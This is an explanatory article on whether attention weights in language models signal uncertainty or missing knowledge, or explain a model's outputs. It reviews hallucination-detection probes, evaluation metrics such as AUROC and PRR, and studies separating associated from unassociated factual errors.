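# Attention patterns as evidence of model uncertainty and as explanations

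## How attention works and what a model's uncertainty could mean

Attention is the mechanism by which a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, carries information from earlier parts of a text to later ones. For each position in the text, it produces numbers called attention weights, which show how strongly that position draws on each token up to that point. Anyone with access to a model's internals can read these weights. Some researchers treat an unusual attention pattern as a warning that the model is uncertain or lacks the fact it needs. Others present the words with the largest weights as the explanation of an answer.

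Whether attention patterns are sound evidence of uncertainty, or sound explanations, depends partly on how a model produces its attention weights and partly on what "uncertain" means, which varies a good deal between papers.

### From tokens to attention weights

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers called a vector. It uses these vectors to compute a probability for every possible next token. To write a sentence, the model picks one token, adds it to the text and runs again.

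The computation in between happens in a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a feedforward block, which works on each position separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this computation as a running total. Every position has a vector, each block takes that vector as input and adds its result to it, and the model converts the final vector at the last position into next-token probabilities.

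An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel, each with its own learned weights. The original transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*, had eight heads in each layer. At each position a head computes three vectors from the running total. Roughly speaking, the query stands for what the position needs, the key for what a token offers as a match, and the value vector is the content that the token passes on when the head attends to it. For position $i$ and an earlier token $j$ the head then computes

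$$s_{i,j} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{i,j} = \frac{e^{s_{i,j}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{i,m}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, v_j .$$

The score $s_{i,j}$ is high when the query and key point in similar directions. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, keeps the scores from growing with the size of the head. The softmax in the middle formula turns the scores into attention weights. The head's output $o_i$ is the attention-weighted average of the value vectors. The model multiplies this output by one more learned matrix before adding it to the running total.

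The sums stop at $i$ because of the causal mask. A model that predicts the next token must not see it in advance, so Vaswani and colleagues set the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero.

The softmax also makes the weights at each position sum to 1. Each attention weight is therefore a share of the total, and it depends only on how that token's score compares with the others. Adding 10 to every score in a row doesn't change the weights. Two heads can produce identical rows even if every token is an excellent match for one head and no token is a match for the other.

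Because a head's attention weights must sum to 1, the head has to put its attention somewhere even when no token is useful. Often it goes to the start token, a special token that many models place at the beginning of every input. A token that absorbs attention in this way is called an attention sink. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved for a simple artificial task that the sum-to-1 rule forces this behaviour, while a form of attention without the rule solves the same task with no attention on the first token.

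Take a single head and the text "Obama born in", with a start token in front. Treat the first two tokens as the prompt and the last two as text that the model generated. The weights here are invented:

| Position | start | Obama | born | in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **start** | 1 | | | |
| **Obama** | 0.7 | 0.3 | | |
| **born** | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | |
| **in** | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Each row shows where one position's attention goes. The first row could not be anything but 1, since the mask leaves the start token only itself. In the last row the head's output is

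$$o_{\text{in}} = 0.5\,v_{\text{start}} + 0.1\,v_{\text{Obama}} + 0.2\,v_{\text{born}} + 0.2\,v_{\text{in}},$$

and this is the row that feeds most directly into the next token, which ought to be something like "Honolulu". The start token has five times the weight of "Obama", which corresponds to a gap of about 1.6 between their scores.

In that last row, half of the attention goes to a token with no content, and only a tenth goes to the one word that identifies whose birthplace is in question. This odd pattern may matter a great deal to the prediction or not at all, because a real model has a table like this for every head in every layer, and the prediction adds up the contributions of all the heads and the feedforward blocks.

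### What "uncertain" can mean

Papers on attention use "uncertainty" for at least four things: predictive uncertainty, missing knowledge, factual errors and unsupported statements. These often occur together, so they are easy to confuse.

Predictive uncertainty is the spread of the model's probabilities over possible next tokens or answers. The usual measure is entropy, $H = -\sum p \log_2 p$. It is 0 when one option has all the probability, about 0.08 bits when two options are split 99 to 1, and 1 bit when two options are equally likely. Entropy over tokens can differ from entropy over answers, because a model that splits its probability between "Honolulu" and "Hawaii" is uncertain about the wording but hardly about the fact.

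Attention is only one influence on how spread out the next-token probabilities are. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found units in the last feedforward block of several models that mostly rescale the final vector. These units, whose effects don't appear in the attention weights, make the probabilities flatter or sharper but barely affect which token is most likely.

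Knowledge is missing when the model lacks the fact that a question asks for. Predictive uncertainty can be high even when no knowledge is missing, as with a fair coin. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) points out that no extra context or training data would let a language model predict the next flip with better than 50 per cent accuracy. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) adds the example of an unfamiliar coin that may be biased. After a few flips, the next one is uncertain both because flips are random and because the bias is unknown. A thousand more flips would remove most of the uncertainty about the bias but none of the randomness. Statisticians call the irreducible part of the uncertainty aleatoric and the part that more knowledge would remove epistemic.

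The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is not entirely firm. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that someone who knew the full physical state of a coin could predict its toss better than chance, so the same uncertainty counts as aleatoric in one analysis and epistemic in another. This is not much of a problem for questions of fact, because it is usually clear which fact is missing.

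Some questions resemble a fair coin toss because they have several equally good answers. If a model knows both main factions in the English Civil War and is asked to name one, it can reasonably split its probability between them. With $N$ equally good answers, each gets a probability of $1/N$. If a detector uses the negative logarithm of that probability, its uncertainty score is $\log N$, however well the model knows the history. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), which uses this example, also describes the opposite case. When a question is too vague to have one answer, models seldom ask what the user meant. Instead, they pick one reading and answer it with apparent confidence, so predictive uncertainty is low even though the model should have asked for clarification.

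Missing knowledge is hard to measure because nobody can list the facts a model contains. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, asked three open models each question six times. They labelled a fact missing if all six answers were wrong and present if all six were right. On TriviaQA, a standard set of trivia questions, about 30 per cent of facts were labelled missing and about 66 per cent present. They then checked the labels by steering, which means adding to the model's internal vectors a direction that separates true answers from false ones. Steering brings in no outside information, so it should help only where the model already has the fact. On average, it corrected 13 to 21 per cent of the models' errors on facts labelled present and 5 to 7 per cent of their errors on facts labelled missing. This difference supports the labels reasonably well, but it also suggests that they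 are approximate, since steering should have corrected almost no errors on missing facts, apart from lucky guesses.

*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) instead uses a larger model to classify a smaller model's uncertainty. The word after "Vänern is the largest lake in" is nearly certain to anyone who knows the lake. If the small model is uncertain about the word and the large one is confident, the small model's uncertainty counts as a lack of knowledge. If both are uncertain, the uncertainty counts as inherent to the text, although the large model may also lack the knowledge.

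A factual error is a false answer, however confident the model is in it. Common misconceptions are the standard example of confident errors. A model trained on many pages that say the Great Wall of China is visible from space may repeat the claim and assign it nearly all of the probability. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, distinguish these errors from what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Their method measures disagreement between repeated answers, so it is designed to detect confabulations and not consistent mistakes.

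Attention does not obviously do better on this point. In *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026) built a detector that combines attention weights with token probabilities, and examined the answers it scored as most and least uncertain. Most of the false answers it scored as least uncertain were common misbeliefs. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat human falsehoods, so many misbeliefs were to be expected, but the result still shows that such a score can miss false answers that many people believe.

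A model can also be wrong about something it knows. In an example from Simhi and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B correctly names the polar bear as Greenland's national animal when asked directly, but switches to the Arctic fox when the prompt urges it to be truthful. Models erred in this way on 3 to 14 per cent of the questions they had answered correctly six times out of six, depending on the model, the prompt and the question set. Under ordinary-looking prompts, they made 9 to 43 per cent of these errors with high certainty, depending on the model and how certainty was measured. Conversely, a model that does not know the answers will still get about half of all yes-or-no questions right.

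A generated statement is unsupported if the supplied source does not back it, whether or not the statement is true. Suppose a model summarizes an article on the 2008 election and writes that Obama was born in Honolulu. The statement is true, but it is unsupported if the article never mentions his birthplace. If the article wrongly said he was born in Chicago, a summary that repeated the error would be false but supported.

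Researchers tend to use "hallucination" for both factual errors and unsupported statements. Farquhar and colleagues complain that the word now covers a vast range of failures with different causes. A detector that catches one kind may not catch another, so readers can conclude little from a result about "hallucinations" unless they know how the researchers decided that an answer was bad.

### How researchers score a detector

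Many attention-based detectors are probes, small classifiers that a researcher trains on a model's internal quantities to predict a label such as correct or incorrect. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026), van Dijk uses one of the simplest kinds, logistic regression:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b).$$

Here $x$ contains one number for each head, summarising that head's attention over the answer, and $\sigma$ maps the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training on labelled answers sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The probe learns whatever separates right from wrong answers in its training set, which may be knowledge or the topic of the question. Other detectors, such as that of Vazhentsev and colleagues, need no labels and apply a fixed formula to the attention weights.

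The most common measure of a detector's performance is the AUROC, the chance that the detector gives a random error a higher uncertainty score than a random correct answer. Suppose a detector gives two errors scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct answers scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The error has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of an error and a correct answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

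AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, so it is convenient for comparing detectors but a poor guide to how useful one would be in practice. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a threshold that flags 80 per cent of the errors and 20 per cent of the correct answers will flag 40 errors and 190 correct answers, so more than four in five alarms will be false.

The prediction rejection ratio, or PRR, is closer to practice. It scores how much answer quality rises when the system withholds its most uncertain answers. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, define it by comparing the curve that a detector produces, as it rejects more and more answers, with the curve for rejecting at random and the curve for an ideal detector:

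$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{area between the detector's curve and the random curve}}{\text{area between the ideal curve and the random curve}}.$$

A PRR of 1 is ideal, and 0 is no better than chance. A negative value means the detector tends to withhold good answers. Unlike AUROC, PRR also works when quality is a matter of degree, as in translation.

In the five-answer example, accuracy starts at 0.6. Dropping the answers one at a time, starting with the one the detector rates most uncertain, changes accuracy to 0.75, 0.67, 1 and 1. An ideal ranking would give 0.75, 1, 1 and 1. The gains over 0.6 add up to about 1.02 for the detector and 1.35 for the ideal ranking, so the PRR, which is the ratio of the two, is roughly 0.75.

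That figure depends on how many rejections are counted. Vazhentsev and colleagues count only the first 50 per cent, because a system that withholds more than half of its answers is seldom practical, while *Why Don't You Know?* counts up to 75 per cent. If the example stops after two rejections, the PRR drops from 0.75 to 0.39, even though the ranking is the same. PRRs from papers with different cut-offs should therefore not be compared.

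The choice of questions matters at least as much. *Why Don't You Know?* introduced 539 sets of three matched questions: one with a single right answer, one with several, and one too vague to answer without clarification. It tested 16 ways of scoring uncertainty on five models. Every method did best, on average, on the single-answer questions, where missing knowledge was the only source of uncertainty. Scoring an answer by its overall probability gave a PRR of 0.58 on those questions, 0.42 on the questions with several right answers, and 0.44 on a mix of vague and single-answer questions. Asking the model to state its own confidence gave 0.61 on the single-answer questions and 0.26 on those with several right answers. For two of the models, however, some methods did slightly better on the questions with several right answers.

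These numbers show why a good score on trivia questions is weak evidence of how a detector will perform in other settings. When each question has one right answer, predictive uncertainty, missing knowledge and factual error mostly rise and fall together, so a detector that tracks any one of them will seem to track them all. None of the 16 methods used attention, so the numbers don't show how much an attention-based detector's score would drop.

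### Three claims about a detector

The head in the earlier example gave "Obama" a weight of 0.1 at the word "in". If such low weights turned out to be typical of wrong answers about birthplaces, and weights around 0.3 were typical of right ones, one might want to draw three conclusions.

The most modest claim is that the attention weight predicts errors. A good AUROC or PRR on new questions establishes this, at least for questions of the same kind. That may be enough in practice. For example, a company can use the signal to send doubtful answers to a human checker without knowing why it works.

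A stronger claim is that the weight is low because the model lacks the relevant knowledge, in this case the birthplace. But low weights on wrong answers could have other causes. The names in those answers may have been rarer and split into more tokens, or the answers may have been longer. Van Dijk moves from the first claim towards this stronger one. The labels in that study record only whether each answer was correct, but van Dijk interprets widely spread attention as a sign that the model lacks reliable knowledge and has no particular token to attend to. That hypothesis is reasonable, but a probe that predicts correctness would give the same results if the hypothesis were false.

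The third claim is that the weight explains the output, meaning that the model named the wrong city partly because this head drew so little from "Obama". If so, raising the weight to 0.3 and changing nothing else should change the answer, or at least its probability. An explanation that passes such tests is called faithful because it matches how the model produced its output. One that people merely find convincing is called plausible.

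Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others. A head might affect all of a model's answers and still be useless for telling right ones from wrong ones. A perfect measure of missing knowledge would still fail to flag the wrong answer "Arctic fox", because the correct answer, "polar bear", was stored in the model.

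## Attention to the subject of a question as a sign of stored knowledge

A model that has stored someone's birthplace must retrieve it while processing the question, and the retrieval may show up in its attention to the person's name. Several detectors therefore treat weak attention to the subject of a question as a sign that the model has nothing relevant to retrieve and will answer incorrectly.

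### How a model recalls a fact

The idea grew out of research on questions that models answer correctly. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". The subject is Beats Music, the other words express the relation, and the correct next token is "Apple". For each model, the researchers used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, and they concluded that recall takes three steps.

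In the early layers, feedforward blocks add facts about the subject to the vector at the subject's last token. The researchers tested this by converting that vector into a ranking of every token in the vocabulary. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In later layers, nearly half of a subject's top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about it. Switching off a run of early feedforward blocks cut this share by about 88 per cent, while switching off attention blocks cut it by less than 30 per cent.

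Next, information about the relation reaches the last token of the prompt. That token then attends to the enriched subject, and heads in the upper layers extract the fact that matches the relation. Geva and colleagues worked out this order with attention knockout, which blocks attention between chosen positions and measures the change in output. Blocking the last token's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking its attention to the other words lowered that probability by 35 to 45 per cent, with the largest effect in earlier layers.

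The heads do more than copy the subject's vector. For 68 per cent of GPT-2's prompts, at least one attention block added a vector to the last position, and the top-ranked token in that vector was the eventual answer. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides the process slightly differently, with attention in the middle layers carrying the subject's information to the last token and the upper layers extracting the answer there. In both accounts, knowledge about the subject reaches the answer through attention.

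Newer models show the same order. *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters by replacing the last token's vector in one prompt with the vector from another. When a model was asked for the capital of France, a vector from a prompt about the language of France made it answer "French". A vector from a prompt about the capital of Japan made it answer "Tokyo", but this worked reliably only when the vector was replaced 10 to 16 layers later. The country's own token carried its identity from the earliest layers, so the delay was in moving that information to the last token.

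Models differ more in where they store facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed the role of early feedforward blocks in GPT-type models but found that Qwen models store factual associations more in their attention blocks.

Geva and colleagues looked only at correct answers, so their results don't show what attention does when the model has no stored fact to extract. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) partly addresses this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal vectors into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. In Google's Gemma 2 models, one direction was active on familiar names such as LeBron James and another on unfamiliar ones such as Wilson Brown, an invented basketball player. Adding the unfamiliar-name direction to the model's vectors made the heads that normally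 extract facts attend less to the name.

That is causal evidence that failing to recognise a subject can weaken attention to it. However, a model can recognise a subject without having stored a particular fact about it. Ferrando and colleagues counted a subject as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, so a player could count as known even if the model lacked the player's birth year.

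### Weak attention as a warning of error

Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Satisfies*, turned the idea into a detector called the SAT Probe. They treat a question as a set of constraints on the answer. "Tell me the year the basketball player Michael Jordan was born in" has one constraint, and the constraint tokens are the player's name. A request for a book by Ernest Hemingway published between 1923 and 1939 has two constraints, the author and the dates. The researchers expected answers to violate a constraint more often when the model's attention to it was weak.

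For each head $h$ in each layer $\ell$, the probe takes the largest attention weight that the last token $T$ gives to any of the constraint tokens $C$:

$$x_{\ell,h} = \max_{c \in C} a^{\ell,h}_{T,c}.$$

Logistic regression then turns these numbers into the probability that the answer satisfies the constraint. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads yields 1,024 numbers per constraint. If there are two constraints, the method multiplies their probabilities. Taking the maximum across a name's tokens avoids deciding in advance which part of the name matters. In "Kelly Oubre Jr.", for example, most of the attention goes to "Oubre" and very little to "Jr." Someone has to mark the constraint tokens first, which is easy for questions built from a template and harder for ordinary conversation.

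Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the probe on Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using ten datasets with over 40,000 prompts. They compared it with the probability the model gave its own answer and, where they could, with the popularity of the subject, which they measured by the number of links on its Wikidata page. These are the AUROCs for the largest model on questions with one constraint:

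| Question | Correct answers | Attention | Answer's probability | Popularity | Attention and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball player's birth year | 66% | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Football team's founding year | 38% | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Film's director | 86% | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Song's performer | 44% | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Person's citizenship | 69% | 0.78 | 0.58 | – | 0.70 |
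| Organisation's headquarters | 66% | 0.74 | 0.74 | – | 0.77 |
| Person's mother tongue | 46% | 0.98 | 0.82 | – | 0.97 |

Attention predicted errors well above chance on every kind of question. It was usually no better than the answer's probability, which is easier to obtain, and was clearly better only on citizenship and mother tongue. A person's name often indicates both. Cheang and colleagues later left citizenship out of their dataset because models can guess it from how a name looks. The 0.98 for mother tongue may therefore have little to do with stored facts about individuals.

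The probe has two practical advantages over the answer's probability. It can work before the model has finished computing. For the two smaller models, attention weights from the first half of the layers gave nearly the same results as those from all layers on most datasets. The probe can also identify which constraint an answer violates. When the largest model had to produce a word with a given first and last letter, the probe's AUROC was 0.88 for the first letter and 0.75 for the last.

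The probes may predict errors partly because attention reflects how popular the subject is. For basketball players, the attention weights alone predicted popularity, with a rank correlation of at least 0.65 in all three models. Models make fewer errors about famous players, so a probe that measured only fame would still predict errors. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained one probe on all seven kinds of question, its AUROC on football teams for the largest model fell to 0.71, below the 0.76 achieved by using popularity as the predictor.

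### Errors that draw on the subject

Cheang and colleagues raised a more basic objection, that some false answers draw on the subject as heavily as true ones do. Suppose a model falsely completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". If it has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston, it is only naming a plausible city. If it says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, the answer is also false, but it probably comes from the many texts that mention Obama and Chicago together. The researchers call the first error an unassociated hallucination and the second an associated one.

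To sort real errors into these groups, they blocked attention from the subject and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $P$ is the distribution before blocking, $Q$ the distribution after it and $M$ the average of the two, then

$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}.$$

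With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 if blocking changes nothing and 1 if the two distributions share no tokens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that blocking attention to "Obama" lowers the probability of "Chicago" from 0.9 to 0.1. Counting all other tokens as one alternative gives a divergence of about 0.53. If blocking attention to "Brenda Johnston" lowers the probability of "Portland" from 0.3 to 0.2, the divergence is about 0.01.

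An error counted as associated if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and as unassociated if it was below. The dataset had 12,293 questions about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth, so the Obama prompts illustrate the idea but were not test items. LLaMA-3-8B answered 3,506 questions correctly and made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

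The researchers then trained probes to separate each kind of error from correct answers. One probe used the attention weights from the last token to the subject, as the SAT Probe does. Others used the model's internal vectors, and two simpler detectors used the answer's probability and the subject's popularity, measured this time by monthly Wikipedia page views. The AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B were:

| Detector | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
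|---|---|---|
| Attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Vector at the subject's last token | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Vector at the prompt's last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Answer's probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Subject's popularity | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Attention thus detects unassociated errors very well but associated errors poorly. With Mistral-7B, the other model in the study, it scored 0.87 on unassociated errors and 0.58 on associated ones. No detector in the table did well on associated errors, although the vector at the last token did better than attention.

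A test on all errors together could easily hide this weakness. Associated errors made up 16 per cent of LLaMA's errors. If a single detector scored 0.92 on unassociated errors and 0.58 on associated ones, its overall AUROC would be $0.84 \times 0.92 + 0.16 \times 0.58$, or about 0.87. It would look like a good detector even though it did little better than chance on about one error in six.

### Obama and Chicago

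Cheang and colleagues illustrate their argument with the completions "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago", which they present as true, and "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago", which is false. The first is also false, because Obama studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts. He taught law in Chicago, so the argument works just as well with "taught" in place of "studied".

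Both prompts begin with "Barack Obama". The causal mask stops a token from drawing on later words, so the enriched vector at "Obama" is identical in the two prompts. It presumably encodes associations with Chicago, Honolulu and much else. A detector that uses only this vector therefore cannot distinguish the true completion from the false one.

The prompts diverge only after the name, when information from "taught" or "born" reaches the last token. The attention heads there should extract Chicago for "taught" and Honolulu for "born", but they may extract Chicago for both if the link between Obama and Chicago is strong enough. In both prompts, the last token could give "Obama" a weight of 0.3, and blocking that attention would change the output a great deal. The weight reflects how much the last token draws from "Obama", so it doesn't show whether the extracted city fits the verb.

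The wrong birthplace also doesn't show that the right one is missing, because the model may have stored Honolulu and still produced Chicago. In an earlier example, the model named the Arctic fox as Greenland's national animal even though it had stored the correct answer. Strong attention to the subject suggests that the model is using something it learned about the subject, but that information may not answer the question.

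### How far the labels decide the result

A weakness of this evidence is that the researchers used attention to define the two kinds of error, then found that attention separates one kind from correct answers much better than the other. They classed an error as unassociated if blocking attention to the subject had little effect, so one would expect those errors to show weak attention to the subject. Cheang and colleagues concede that, given how they labelled the errors, blocking is expected to have a strong effect on associated errors.

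The threshold makes the comparison more lopsided because the paper used it to divide only the errors by their dependence on the subject. Correct answers with a below-average shift stayed in the same group as those with a large one. The probe therefore had to separate errors selected for low dependence on the subject from correct answers of every kind, which is easier than separating them from correct answers that depend on it equally little. An AUROC for that fairer comparison would be more informative, but the paper doesn't give one.

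The researchers also corrupted the vectors at the subject tokens, one layer at a time, to check that the groups differ in more than their response to blocking. In a separate test, they did the same at the last token. In both cases, the output changed about as much for associated errors as for correct answers, and much less for unassociated errors.

The result for the subject tokens adds only a little evidence. Information about the subject can reach other tokens only through attention, so corrupting the subject tokens and blocking attention to them interrupt the same path at different points. Corrupting the last token is a more independent test because it changes neither the subject tokens nor the path from them.

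Some of the best support comes from measurements made without intervening on the model. In the middle layers of LLaMA-3-8B, the subject's vectors were almost the same length for associated errors as for correct answers, but about 5 per cent shorter for unassociated errors. By layer 25, the last-token vectors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors, but about 0.5 among unassociated errors, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. This would be expected if little information about the individual subject had reached the last token in the unassociated cases, leaving vectors shaped mainly by the wording of the prompt.

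These checks make it unlikely that the labels are just a by-product of blocking attention, but they do not show that errors fall into two naturally distinct types. Dependence on the subject may well vary continuously, with the average for correct answers serving as a convenient threshold.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, reached a similar conclusion without sorting errors by attention. They invented 20,000 people, each with a birth city, university, employer and other attributes, and trained small models on descriptions of some of them. A setting called $\rho$ controlled how often a surname determined an attribute. Surnames carried no information at $\rho = 0$ and determined the attribute nine times out of ten at $\rho = 0.9$, with the rest assigned at random.

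As $\rho$ rose, the AUROC of the detectors, which included an attention-based score, several measures of predictive uncertainty and a probe on the model's internal vectors, fell sharply. The researchers then tested two larger open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. All the detectors did worse as the things named in the question and in the model's answer appeared together more often in Wikipedia. For the pairs that appeared together most often, most detectors were barely better than chance.

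The surname experiment also shows that associated errors can involve missing knowledge. A model with no facts about a particular person can still have learned that people with that surname usually come from a certain city, so its answer would draw heavily on the name. In the Obama example, by contrast, an association may override a fact the model has.

### What attention adds to popularity

Subject popularity alone separated LLaMA's unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.87, against 0.92 for attention. For a randomly chosen pair of one error and one correct answer, popularity ranked the two in the wrong order about 13 per cent of the time, and attention about 8 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 0.856 to 0.883 for popularity and 0.889 to 0.950 for attention, do not quite overlap. For Mistral, attention scored 0.87, and the paper gives conflicting figures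 for popularity, 0.81 in one table and 0.84 in another.

The types of error also varied with the subject's fame. Cheang and colleagues divided LLaMA's subjects into three groups by popularity. Unassociated errors fell from 94 per cent of all answers about the least popular subjects to 34 per cent about the most popular, while associated errors rose from 1 to 14 per cent. Associated errors, which attention hardly helps to detect, therefore made up nearly three in ten errors about the most popular subjects.

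It is unclear how much of attention's small advantage over Wikipedia page views reflects knowledge of the particular fact. Page views only roughly track how often a subject appeared in the training data, since a name may be common in that data but attract few visitors on Wikipedia. Attention could do better than page views merely because it measures familiarity with the subject more accurately. This would fit the finding that unfamiliarity with a name causes fact-extracting heads to attend less to it.

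The film questions in the SAT Probe study are some evidence that attention adds information beyond popularity. For Llama-2-70B, popularity scored 0.55, barely better than guessing, and attention scored 0.73. But the popularity measure was crude there too, and the gap for football teams was only 0.01.

A better test would compare subjects of equal popularity, or measure how much adding attention improves a detector based on popularity. Neither Yuksekgonul and colleagues nor Cheang and colleagues reports such a comparison; the combined detector in the SAT Probe study used attention with the answer's probability rather than with popularity. Asking several questions about the same person would be more revealing still, because a detector based on popularity gives the same score to a question about Obama's wife and one about his mother's date of birth. Attention can differ between the two questions,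 and if it tracked which answer was wrong, it would reflect more than the subject's popularity.

### Teaching a model to refuse

The two kinds of error also respond differently to refusal tuning, which trains a model to decline questions it would otherwise get wrong. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA-3-8B to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors and to give its original answers to 1,000 that it had answered correctly. On new questions, the model refused 82 per cent of those that had produced unassociated errors but only 28 per cent of those that had produced associated ones. It also refused 29.5 per cent of the questions it had answered correctly before the training, so it was no more likely to refuse a question that had produced an associated error than one it had answered correctly.

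Training on associated errors also worked poorly. The model then refused 33 per cent of new questions that had produced associated errors and 23.5 per cent of those that had produced unassociated errors. The researchers' explanation is that unassociated errors leave similar vectors at the last token, which gives the model a common pattern to learn, while associated errors leave vectors as varied as those of correct answers.

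Wang and colleagues found that as the link between their invented people's surnames and attributes grew stronger, models they had trained to say "I don't know" did so less often about people who weren't in the training data. The models also became less accurate about people who were in it. Models with a billion parameters were no more robust than models with 100 million.

### Wrong answers when the right one is readable

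Unassociated errors are the most consistent with missing knowledge, but a wrong answer is weak evidence that the model lacks the right one. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for correct answers inside models that had failed to give them. In their main tests, eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models (1 to 8 billion parameters) each answered 500 questions from PopQA, a dataset that covers both famous and obscure subjects.

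An answer counted as readable if its first token could be decoded from the model's intermediate layers more strongly than the first tokens of other answers to the same type of question. The answer was readable in 23 to 43 per cent of failures, depending on the model and on which of three decoding methods was used. The three methods agreed on only 10 to 16 per cent of failures. A control probe trained on shuffled labels still flagged 10 to 15 per cent, so part of the readable share may be noise, but in every model the probe trained on the real labels found 14 to 21 percentage points more readable answers than the control.

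The model therefore sometimes has evidence for the right answer but gives another token more support at the end. Ruscio and Thompson raised the final support for the right answer to a level typical of the model's successes. The model then began 83 to 92 per cent of the answers it had previously got wrong with the right token, but only about 30 to 38 per cent became fully correct. Since the method requires knowing the right answer, it shows that more support often fixes the first token but not why the support was low. These figures come from a corrected version of the work, which fixed an error in reading the final layer that had distorted several earlier results.

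The study supports Cheang and colleagues' view that an error need not mean that the model had nothing to recall. But it also suggests that failures can arise after information about the subject has reached the last token. A detector that reads only attention to the subject would not directly detect such a failure.

Ruscio and Thompson studied questions that a model answered correctly in one prompt format and wrongly in another. They copied parts of the computation from the successful prompt into the failing one. Copying the last token's vector as it entered the final quarter of the layers restored the right first token in 56 to 89 per cent of cases. Copying only the feedforward outputs from those layers restored it in 50 to 90 per cent, and copying only the attention outputs did so in 24 to 64 per cent. The attention outputs beat those copied from a different question by a statistically significant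 margin in only two of the eight models. These estimates are rough because each model had only 18 to 45 pairs of prompts, and they don't prove that feedforward blocks matter more than attention.

Ruscio and Thompson did not measure how strongly the last token attended to the subject in either format. Their pairs of prompts would be well suited to this, because the subject, its popularity and the stored fact are the same in both formats. If attention to the subject were weaker in the failing format, neither popularity nor missing knowledge could explain the difference.

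## Attention to a supplied text and unsupported statements

When a model works from a document, it doesn't need to have memorized the facts because they are in the prompt, but it can still write statements that the document doesn't support. Several detectors assume that a model has to draw on the source to report it accurately, so text it writes while attending mostly to its own earlier words is more likely to be invented.

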